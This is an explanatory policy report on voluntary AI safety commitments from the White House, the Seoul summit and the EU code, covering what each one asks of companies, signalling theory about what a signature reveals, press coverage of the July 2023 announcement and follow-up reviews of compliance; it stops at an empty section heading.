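# Signing voluntary AI safety commitments and codes of practice: what a company's signature tells policymakers and what it has earned

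## What have AI companies signed, and what does each document ask of them?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make at a government's request, with no legal penalty written into them. Governments began collecting them in 2023, when chatbots had reached a mass public and hardly any laws dealt directly with the models behind them. The three most important documents are the commitments the White House obtained in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the "EU code"). Others include a White House accord in September 2026.

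A signatory is a company that has formally agreed to one of these documents. Signing is quick, because an executive only has to agree and a government adds the company's name to a list. Compliance means doing what the signed text says. It can take years, and much of it happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see it. Governments have given signatories praise, legal advantages and some political leeway. The main question in this report is whether policymakers have given these things for the signature or for the compliance that was supposed to follow. The answer depends partly on how the documents are worded, since nobody can show that a company has broken a promise too vague to test.

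### The White House commitments (2023)

In July 2023 President Biden's administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple became the 16th company to sign in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these three rounds, then scores each company's conduct.

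The White House published the July text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and grouped the eight promises under three headings. Under "safety", companies promise to red-team their models, which means having people try to provoke dangerous or harmful behaviour before others do. Staff and outside experts are both to test for hacking, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, bias, and help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Companies also promise to "work toward" sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, through a forum they set up or join.

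Under "security", companies promise to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who holds them can run a copy of the model. Only staff whose jobs require it should have access, and the company should have a programme for detecting insider threats. Companies also promise to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

The remaining four commitments come under "trust". Companies will develop watermarks or similar marks so that people can recognise AI-generated audio and images. They will publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety test results. They will prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

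These promises vary in how easily anyone could hold a company to them. An outsider can find out whether a company's bug bounty covers its AI systems, but it is much harder to say what would break the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues judged that the text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, and had to turn it into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. They also point out that only the promise of public reports requires a company to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven in full without leaving any public evidence that it had.

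Where promises in the July text mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A frontier model is a general AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, and the White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of what was then available. The promises on red-teaming and reporting therefore covered no model already on the market. They also didn't require a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 to test or report on a better one that still trailed GPT-4. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out the restriction within days.

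The administration rewrote that clause for the September round. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which accompanied the eight new signatures, covers models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. The change matters most for companies in the middle of the field, because a developer well behind OpenAI now owed red-teaming and a report when it surpassed its own best model, even if another company already had a better one. Neither version covered smaller and cheaper models that fell short of a company's flagship.

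The September text is looser in other places. Companies carry out red-teaming and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", and they need to address the listed dangers only where these are relevant to a model's capabilities and use. A new preamble recognises that companies have different responsibilities. This was reasonable, since the September group included firms that largely do not develop their own models, but it also gave every signatory more room to conclude that a given promise did not apply.

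Neither text contains a deadline. The companies intended their promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House's September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), calls them a "bridge to government action". The administration assigned nobody to monitor the companies in the meantime. Wang and colleagues call this a key design flaw. The criticism seems right, because without a monitor the government had no routine way of learning whether the companies kept their promises.

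### The Seoul commitments (2024)

On 21 May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The two countries were co-hosting the second in a series of international AI summits. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories. They included the large American developers, among them Elon Musk's xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. The news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

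Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a company's main duty is to publish a safety framework stating which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. The signatories had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish one. The full text is in AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

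A signatory that worries its model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon must first assess that risk before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must then set a threshold at which the risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose that threshold, and give concrete examples. It must also monitor how close each model comes to the threshold and describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below it, such as changes to the model's behaviour or tighter protection of its weights. If no safeguards can do that, the signatory has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

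That last promise is the strongest in either the White House or the Seoul text, but how much it restricts a company depends entirely on the threshold, which each company sets for itself. The signatories agreed that thresholds should reflect "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed one. They did not agree on a common level, so a company with a lenient threshold can keep the promise while stopping later than a stricter company, or not at all. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops if they publish the change and their reasons.

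The transparency duties are similarly loose. Signatories promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as their home government. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework. On a literal reading, a company can meet that last duty by saying that no outsiders take part.

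The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of existing best practices that repeats the eight White House promises nearly item by item, so companies in Paris, Abu Dhabi and Beijing took on much of what the American firms had promised the year before. The Seoul definition of "frontier AI" covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer some distance behind the leaders can argue that none of its models are in scope, as it could under the July 2023 White House text.

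The text sets no penalty and appoints no body to monitor compliance. A reader could at least check, without anyone's cooperation, whether a company had published a framework by the date of the French summit. None of the White House promises had such a deadline.

### The EU code (2025)

The EU code is also voluntary, but it builds on a binding law, the AI Act. The Act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Such a model can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. The most capable of these models are classed as posing "systemic risk", and their providers have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

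The Act states these duties broadly. Article 56 (in the Future of Life Institute's online edition) requires the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice that spell them out. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which the Commission says involved three rounds of consultation and more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states. The Commission published the resulting code on 10 July 2025.

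It has three chapters. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out the commitments in each:

- Transparency has one commitment. Signatories keep up-to-date documentation of each model, supply it to companies that build products on the model, and hand it to the AI Office on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.
- Copyright also has one. Signatories adopt and follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting cases where rightsholders have reserved their rights.
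- Safety and security has ten, and concerns only the providers of models with systemic risk.

The safety and security chapter follows the same logic as the Seoul commitments in far more detail. A signatory adopts a safety framework, identifies a model's systemic risks and analyses each one, using model evaluations among other required methods. It sets criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to decide whether to continue developing or selling the model. It also puts safeguards and cybersecurity in place, assigns responsibility inside the company and reports serious incidents. The cybersecurity commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters the public can already download, presumably because stealing it would gain a thief little.

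The code differs most from the Seoul commitments in who can read the documents. A signatory must notify the AI Office of its framework. It must also write a report on each model covered by the chapter before putting the model on the market, and send that report to the AI Office. The public may see less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only "as necessary".

A company that declines to sign the code of practice still has the same duties under the AI Act. The Act has applied to all providers of new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission explains that a non-signatory must prove compliance by other means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the company to show how those measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the measures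 in the code it declined to sign. A signatory gains an easier way to prove that it obeys the law, along with what the Commission calls "increased trust".

Companies can also sign only some chapters. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, a list that changes over time, and separately notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI must still meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but without the easier way to prove that it does. Article 56 allows a company with no systemic-risk model to commit only to the duties that apply to every provider, so a small company's absence from the safety chapter is not evidence of its attitude to safety.

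Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act). These fines are for breaches of the Act, and the code has no penalty of its own. A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which demand documents or answers from a provider, on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

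### The three documents compared

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | US government under President Biden | UK and South Korean governments | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Date | July 2023; revised text September 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 10 July 2025 |
| Signatories | 16 (7, then 8, then Apple) | 20 (16, then 4) | 21, plus xAI for one chapter; the list changes |
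| Main duty | Test new top models, protect their weights, report on them publicly | Publish a safety framework with thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below them | Document models, follow a copyright policy and, for the most advanced models, assess and limit systemic risk |
| Deadline | None | The French summit, February 2025 | None for signing; the AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 |
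| Who checks | Nobody appointed | Nobody appointed | The AI Office |
| Penalty | None | None | None in the code; fines under the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

### What a signature establishes

The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere". That description fits the American and Seoul documents equally well. An observer learns from a signature what the company is willing to promise in public, but not whether it was already doing these things or will start.

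In Europe, a company can sign the code without following it, and could in principle follow it and still break the AI Act. According to one of the code's stated objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office has the power to determine whether a signatory is following the code and whether it is complying with the Act. For the first year, though, the Office undertook to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, so until August 2026 signing brought some leniency before anyone had established compliance.

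Officials in Washington, London and Seoul could not send inspectors or threaten fines. On the day of an announcement, the list of signatories was the evidence they had for telling companies apart.

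## Why would an official read a signature as a sign of a safe company?

An official usually can't find out directly how carefully a company handles its models, because the work happens inside the company, which decides how much of it to describe. Specialists have the same difficulty. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers on public documents and a survey that only five of them answered. The Institute admits that it cannot verify the companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It doesn't try to judge what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

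A minister's adviser has less time than the Institute and usually less expertise, but can check in a minute whether a company's name is on a list. The answer is public, every company faces the same question, and understanding the result takes no technical knowledge. That makes a signature a natural credibility marker, an easily observed fact that outsiders use to judge how far to trust a company on safety. How reliable the marker is depends on which companies sign.

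### When a signal carries information

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analyzes a similar problem in hiring. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be, so they go by what they can see, and they learn from experience which facts tend to accompany good work. Spence calls the facts an applicant cannot change "indices" and those an applicant can change by spending money or effort "signals". The paper's main example of a signal is education, which in the model does not make a worker more productive.

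Suppose half of all workers produce 1 unit of value and the other half produce 2. A unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger workers only 0.5, because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A stronger worker who studies keeps 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, which is more than the uneducated wage of 1. A weaker worker who studied would keep only 0.5, so weaker workers don't study. Employers then find that their educated workers are more productive, and keep paying them more. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the workers the same way.

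Now suppose the requirement is only 0.4 units. Employers pay 1.5, the average value of all workers, to anyone who meets it, and still pay 1 to anyone who doesn't. Even a weaker worker gains by studying, since 1.5 minus 0.4 leaves 1.1, which is more than 1. So everybody gets the education, and it "conveys no useful information". The requirement can still last indefinitely, because employers would assume that anyone without the education is a weak worker, and they never find out whether they are right, since nobody applies without it.

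If signing works like education in a job market, with government praise and trust as the wage, an official learns something from a signature only when careless companies are less likely to sign than careful ones. That requires signing to be a greater burden for careless companies.

Free signals can quickly become uninformative. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes an online hiring platform where workers could mark themselves, for free, as available for 30 or more hours a week. At first, workers who used the mark were more likely to sign contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers used it however busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than workers who claimed limited availability. The researchers then tested a badge that workers had to rent.

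### How far a signature should move an official

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect by combining what an official believed beforehand with how often each type of company signs. The figures here are invented, since nobody knows the real rates.

Imagine 200 companies, of which 100 are careful and 100 careless, with no way to tell them apart. If 95% of the careful ones and 90% of the careless ones sign a commitment, there are 185 signatories and 95 of them are careful. In the usual notation:

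P(careful | signed) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

The signature raises the official's estimate of the chance that the company is careful from 50% to about 51%. A refusal has a larger effect. Only 5 careful and 10 careless companies refuse, so the chance that a refuser is careful falls to about 33%.

If instead 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones sign, 80 of the 100 signatories are careful, and a signature raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to 80%. The number of signatories falls by almost half, but each signature is much stronger evidence of care. A government that seeks a long list therefore makes it harder for officials to learn from a signature.

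Several weak signatures together are still weak evidence that a company is safe. A company that signs three documents, each with the 95% and 90% rates, has only a 54% chance of being safe, and even that figure assumes the three decisions were independent. The same executives make all three under much the same pressures, so the second and third signatures add less than the first.

### What signing costs an AI company

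A careful company already tests its models and guards their weights, so promising to do these things adds little work. A careless company that means to keep the promise would have to start doing all of this, and may decide not to sign. But a careless company that expects nobody to check can sign without doing the work, and may even find signing easier than a scrupulous competitor that would feel bound to do it. Whether a signature distinguishes careful companies from careless ones therefore depends heavily on whether companies expect anyone to enforce the commitment.

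*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. It sorts these signals by the kind of cost and gives examples for AI companies.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example for an AI company |
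|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it backs down from a public commitment | Releasing key information about a model, including its dangerous capabilities |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Investing in facilities for testing models |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Committing to monitor incidents in real time |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can offset the cost | Publishing impact assessments and the results of internal audits |

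CSET lists public commitments to test and evaluate AI models as a way of tying hands. This is the best theoretical support for officials who take signatures seriously, but it holds only if an audience notices when a company breaks its promise and penalizes it. Under the White House and Seoul commitments, nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their promises.

The EU code is harder for a careless company to sign, because signatories take on continuing work, such as tracking and reporting serious incidents, and the AI Office can check whether they do it. But much of that work follows from the AI Act, which also binds companies that refuse to sign, so signing adds less work than the length of the code suggests.

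Imbrie and colleagues gave more weight to companies' actions than to their promises. They judged that Anthropic made its commitment to safety more credible by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, because it risked losing revenue by waiting. They considered OpenAI's long "system card" on the risks of GPT-4 a less effective signal, because the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it by pushing competitors to rush out their own products. Toner, a co-author, was then on OpenAI's board, so she had both inside knowledge and a stake in the comparison.

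### Why a refusal is hard to read

Companies have reasons for refusing to sign that have little to do with safety. An official who ignores the signatories and looks only for missing names could therefore misjudge a company, even though a refusal was far more informative than a signature in the first example.

Suppose another 10 companies in each group refuse because their lawyers sincerely object to the text. The refusers are now 15 careful companies and 20 careless ones, so the chance that a refuser is careful rises from 33% to 43%. If careful companies are more likely to object, because they expect to have to keep whatever they sign, a refusal can even become evidence that a company is careful. With 15 extra refusals among the careful and 5 among the careless, a refuser has a 57% chance of being careful, which is higher than the official's starting estimate.

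The EU code gives companies several such reasons. Meta cited legal objections when it declined to sign. The AI Act binds Meta anyway, so an official would be wrong to read its refusal to sign as a refusal to accept the Act's safety duties.

A partial signature is also easy to misread. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, developers had asked the Commission to let them choose among parts of the code, and many in the creative industries feared that companies would drop the copyright chapter. Dropping it would reveal something about how a company obtains training data, but perhaps nothing about how it tests for biological weapons risk. Spence similarly notes that a signal about a worker can be informative for some types of job and not for others.

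The Future of Life Institute records "no public stance" on the EU code for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, while Meta "declined to sign". None of the four appears on the list of signatories, so an official working only from that list can't tell Meta's refusal from the other companies' silence.

### Who counts signatures

Outsiders use signatures as evidence about companies. Two of the 37 indicators in the *AI Safety Index* record whether a company signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments. The index describes signing the EU code as showing "voluntary compliance" with the AI Act's duties, although a company can sign without complying. The Seoul indicator is more informative because it also records whether the company has published the safety framework it promised. For Z.ai and Mistral, it records that they signed but that the framework "is not published".

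Seven experts grade the companies, each in the areas they know, and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, so a signature doesn't earn a fixed number of points. Four companies had no published framework (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral), and the Institute reports that their scores in the safety frameworks category rose only for "signing" relevant commitments. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The credit was small, since DeepSeek and Mistral still received an F in that category and the other two a D-.

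The overall scores offer a rough test of whether companies that sign behave better. The four that signed the whole EU code (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral) average 1.82 on a scale where an A is 4.0, while the other five average 0.84. Signing does seem to go with higher scores, but nine companies are a small sample and the signature itself counts towards the score. The signatories' scores also vary widely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold the top three places, while Mistral, which signed both the code and the Seoul commitments, comes last with 0.33. Meta refused to sign the code and is fourth with 1.32, up from sixth in the previous edition.

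The Institute itself found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' conduct, and concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". A reader of the full document can weigh that warning against the rows for signatures, but most people will see only the ranking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades and the changes in rank, and a reader can't tell from a letter grade that signatures counted towards it.

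Officials have also attached trust to signing. The European Commission says that signatories who adhere to the code will have more "legal certainty and trust" than if they had proved compliance in another way, so two companies could obey the AI Act equally well and receive different amounts of trust. The Commission says this is because providers that adhere to the code are open about the measures they take. That is a sensible reason to trust a company once it has been open, but a company that signs has only promised to be open.

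### What a cheap promise can still do

The best reply to all this is that a promise may be worth having even if it reveals nothing when a company makes it. Spence's job applicants enter the market so rarely that they have no reputation for honesty to protect, so their signals have to be expensive. AI companies deal with the same governments and reporters year after year, and a company caught breaking one promise may find that officials doubt the next. A signature also gives critics a text to quote, so they can say that a company agreed to test its model, not only that it ought to have.

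Some evidence suggests that companies remember what they signed. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says the company is publishing it "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House". This doesn't show that the commitments caused the publication, because OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it made them. The commitments may still have made the practice harder to drop.

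Pledges have also made it easier to see when companies back down. The Future of Life Institute criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds, and Axios made this its headline. A company that had never made such a pledge could not have been criticised for abandoning it. But the four companies weakened or voided their pledges anyway, so whatever criticism they expected was not enough to stop them.

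This defence of easily made promises works only if somebody later compares the company's conduct with the text. Employers in Spence's model do this, because they see how well the people they hired work and revise their beliefs before hiring again. An official who relies on the signature alone skips that step. Past conduct is also better evidence than a signature, because it is closer to what Spence calls an index. A careless company that has released an untested model cannot change that fact, though it can still sign a new commitment whenever a government asks.

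## How did the press report the July 2023 White House commitments?

Most legislators and members of the public probably knew the White House text mainly through news reports, so journalists strongly influenced whether the seven companies got credit simply for signing.

No published content analysis of the coverage appears to exist. Nine reports of the July announcement, most of them by large American outlets, give a rough idea of it, but the sample is too small and informal to show how common any kind of coverage was across the press.

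### Headlines

Most headlines described an agreement, and several began with the White House. The Associated Press (AP) report, by O'Brien and Miller (2023), appeared on the PBS website as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms*. The news site Axios used *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), and The New York Times used *Pressured by Biden, A.I. Companies Agree to Guardrails on New Tools* (2023). Silicon Republic, an Irish technology site outside the nine, opened *Major AI makers commit to watermark their content* (2023) by calling the announcement "a big win for the Biden administration's efforts to regulate AI".

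NPR, Bloomberg and CBS News used plainer wording. NPR's headline was *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), Bloomberg's was *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), and CBS's was *AI companies agree to voluntary safeguards, Biden announces*. Of the nine outlets, only CBS and the technology site TechCrunch put "voluntary" in the headline, and TechCrunch put the word in quotation marks in *Top AI companies visit the White House to make 'voluntary' safety commitments* (2023).

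Only one of the nine headlines, from the conservative newswire the Daily Caller News Foundation, was openly dismissive. It announced Big Tech's "vows" and added *But Experts Are Unimpressed*. Elsewhere, the technology site TechRadar wrote in its headline that companies "can ignore pledges if they want".

Outlets that reprint an agency's story often write their own headline, which can be stronger than the text. In Fortune's headline for the AP story (2023), the companies agreed "to follow a set of A.I. safety rules". "Rules" suggests that somebody will enforce them, but the story described voluntary commitments.

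Other editors focused on watermarking, one of the eight promises. Reuters ran Bartz and Hu's *OpenAI, Google, others pledge to watermark AI content for safety*, and The Washington Post ran *Top tech firms sign White House pledge to identify AI-generated images* (2023). Watermarks are easy to picture and explain. But someone who read only those headlines would not have known that the companies had also promised to test whether their models could help with biological weapons, and would have had no reason to ask later if they had done so.

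### Further down the page

The body text was much more sceptical. The table shows where each of the nine reports first used the word "voluntary", where it first pointed out that nobody would enforce or check the promises, and whether it compared the promises with what the companies already did.

| Report | First "voluntary" | Lack of enforcement or checks | Comparison with existing practice | Main people quoted |
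|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Miller (AP) | Second sentence | Third sentence | No | James Steyer of Common Sense Media, Senator Schumer, Microsoft |
| Axios | First sentence | Midway | No | White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar, a software trade group, Steyer |
| McCallum (BBC) | Near the end | Absent | No | Biden, Meta |
| Bloomberg | Ninth paragraph | Ninth paragraph, in part | Yes | Biden, chief of staff Jeff Zients, Meta, Microsoft, Google |
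| CBS News | Headline | Absent, though it called the pledges broad | No | Biden, Senator Warner |
| Daily Caller News Foundation | Summary above the story | Summary above the story | No | Three policy analysts |
| NPR | Second paragraph | Fourth paragraph | No | Zients, two professors |
| The New York Times | First sentence | Eleventh paragraph | Yes | Biden, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Paul Barrett of New York University |
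| TechCrunch | Headline | Third paragraph | No | Nobody |

All nine reports used the word "voluntary", seven of them at or near the top. Six made clear that the announcement included no way to enforce the commitments. NPR's Deepa Shivaram said this just before quoting Zients, who promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government" to enforce them and then said that legislation was needed. Bloomberg made the point only in part, noting that no outside group had to approve a model before release and that companies had to report risks but not eliminate them.

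The BBC report gave a better impression of the companies. McCallum wrote that they "have committed to managing risks posed by the tech", listed four promises and quoted no critic.

The press credited the signing mostly in headlines, and much of that credit went to the White House. The articles gave the companies less. The headlines still matter for policymakers, because a busy official may see a dozen of them about an agreement for every article they read most of the way through.

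The nine reports were weakest on whether the promises were new, which only two of them addressed. Bloomberg wrote that the package "formalizes and expands some measures already being undertaken" by the big companies. The New York Times, in a story reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, cited experts who thought the companies' practices already reflected the promises. It also pointed out that the companies would want to protect their model code anyway, since it is their intellectual property.

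The AI newsletter The Batch wrote in *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* that the companies may already have been following most of the guidelines. The law firm Slaughter and May asked in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* whether the promise to disclose information would make any company release more than it was happy to.

None of the nine reports mentioned that the promises on testing and reporting covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The AP came closest. O'Brien and Miller first wrote that some commitments called for outside oversight of "commercial AI systems", but the later version printed in the Macau Daily Times changed this to "the next generation of AI systems", which is much nearer to what the companies had agreed to. Many readers of the other reports could reasonably have believed that ChatGPT was about to undergo independent testing.

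None of the nine news reports named a company that had not signed. NPR reported that officials would not confirm whether other companies would join. The coverage treated the signatories as a group, so readers could not use a signature to tell a careful company from a careless one.

### Critics and supporters

Steyer, whose nonprofit campaigns on children and media, was the critic reporters turned to most. O'Brien and Miller quoted his view that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge", and Axios quoted him on the "lip service" from social media companies. His full statement, published in Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), was warmer and began by commending the White House, but the reporters chose the sceptical part.

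Other critics objected to the companies' influence over the commitments. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that people with a financial stake in AI should take part in the conversation but not lead it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, argued that established firms like such agreements because they can shape the terms to their advantage while newcomers have no say.

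The analysts in the Daily Caller News Foundation report disagreed about whether the companies or the government had more power. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation called the commitment "toothless" and thought Microsoft was "calling the shots". Charles Sauer of the Market Institute saw a government "strong-arming these companies". The disagreement affects how much the signatures were worth as evidence. If the companies shaped the text to suit themselves, signing demanded little of them, and if the White House pushed them into it, their signatures mainly reflect that pressure. Bloomberg's reporters leaned towards the second account, describing months of behind-the-scenes lobbying and a May meeting at which Biden and Vice President Harris warned executives that industry was responsible for the safety of its products.

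Supporters mostly praised the commitments as a beginning. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation thought they would at best buy time to agree on which rules needed the force of law. Senator Mark Warner told CBS News they were "a step in the right direction" but said regulation had to follow. Caleb Withers of CNAS welcomed the emphasis on third-party testing, since there was no straightforward way to find all of a system's dangerous capabilities. Ten days later, Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published the most enthusiastic defence, *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), which conceded that the commitments were easy to criticise as too weak, too vague and too late.

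Reporters also disagreed about the effect on legislation. Axios warned that Congress could use the commitments "as a rationale to slow-walk harder-edged legislation", and compared them with the Obama administration's soft touch towards social media. The New York Times considered the agreement unlikely to slow new laws, because its promises were "largely the lowest common denominator". But it said the standards gave the companies a way to forestall or shape regulation and to signal that they were handling the technology thoughtfully.

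Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, gave the most detailed assessment of the time in *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?* (2023), which went through the eight promises one by one. He thought that getting bitter rivals to agree to anything was "a step forward". On the first promise, he noted that the companies already red-teamed their models and that the text gave little detail on what the tests should cover or who should run them. He found the watermarking promise interesting but open to interpretation. Overall, he judged the deal "more symbolic than substantive" because it had no enforcement mechanism and many of the promises matched precautions already in place.

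Roose still considered the commitments a reasonable first step. He thought the companies had learned from earlier technology firms that ignored Washington until they were in trouble, and that engaging with Washington early was to their advantage. That advantage can fairly be called a reward for signing, since a company can engage early without changing how it builds anything.

Prabhakar, who directed the White House's science office, told Axios that it was "a bad place to be" for the government to have no way of knowing whether a given AI product was safe, which helps to explain why officials valued the signatures. The commitments did little to solve that problem. The White House could not give Axios a timeline for companies to report on themselves or for anyone else to check their progress.

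### The later signatures

The administration gave the second round less ceremony. Biden had appeared with the first seven companies, but in September 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Zients hosted the eight new ones, according to the White House. Ordoñez (2023) reported the new signatures for NPR alongside the administration's work on an executive order, and summarised the promises in four short items, including testing before release and disclosure of AI-generated content. The list did not reflect the rewritten scope clause, so a reader would have assumed that both groups signed the same commitments.

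Apple's signature in July 2024 was an even smaller event. The White House announced it in the title of *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which also covered progress on Biden's executive order, such as the hiring of more than 200 AI specialists across the government. By then the commitments were a year old, and reporters had enough of a record to ask what the earlier signatories had done to carry them out.

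### The check-ups a year later

For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done under each commitment. The magazine concluded that the commitments had brought better red-teaming and watermarks, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Nonnecke was among the experts who reviewed the companies' progress for the magazine. The evidence of progress came largely from the companies' own accounts, so it was strongest for products outsiders could see, such as watermarking tools, and weakest for testing.

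The newsletter Transformer looked for failures, and its verdict was that adherence was "patchy". Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relied heavily on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch. Its findings on particular companies were:

- OpenAI ran a bug bounty that excluded problems with its models. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that the company had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week, and a whistleblower's remark that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.
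- Microsoft did not appear to test its models for the ability to copy themselves, which the July text names explicitly. Its bug bounty left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, or help with misuse.
- Meta had the same two gaps. A spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-replication.
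- Google had a bounty with similar exclusions.

Transformer reported nothing against Anthropic or Inflection, and it mentioned Amazon only to report an executive's praise for the commitments as a foundation for work with governments. Its author disclosed that their partner worked at Google DeepMind.

It is unclear whether some of these failures broke the commitments. Stein-Perlman counted OpenAI's narrow bug bounty as a failure, but said that a bounty excluding many model issues "arguably complies" because the commitment is so loosely worded. Transformer did not mention that, under the July scope clause, Microsoft and Meta could have argued that they did not have to test models for self-replication if those models had not surpassed GPT-4.

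Journalists also lacked access. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital rights group, told Transformer that the public did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what they were testing for. Unless a company said so, reporters could not confirm that a test had taken place, and a year later the press was in much the same position as Prabhakar in 2023. Academics also had to rely on company disclosures to score all 16 signatories for Wang and colleagues' study.

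## How did two US administrations treat the companies that signed in 2023?

President Biden's administration praised the companies that signed the 2023 commitments and kept citing their signatures as its own achievement. President Trump's administration gave the commitments little attention, and later asked several of the same companies to make new voluntary commitments. Signing explains only a small part of how either administration treated these companies.

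### Praise and access under Biden

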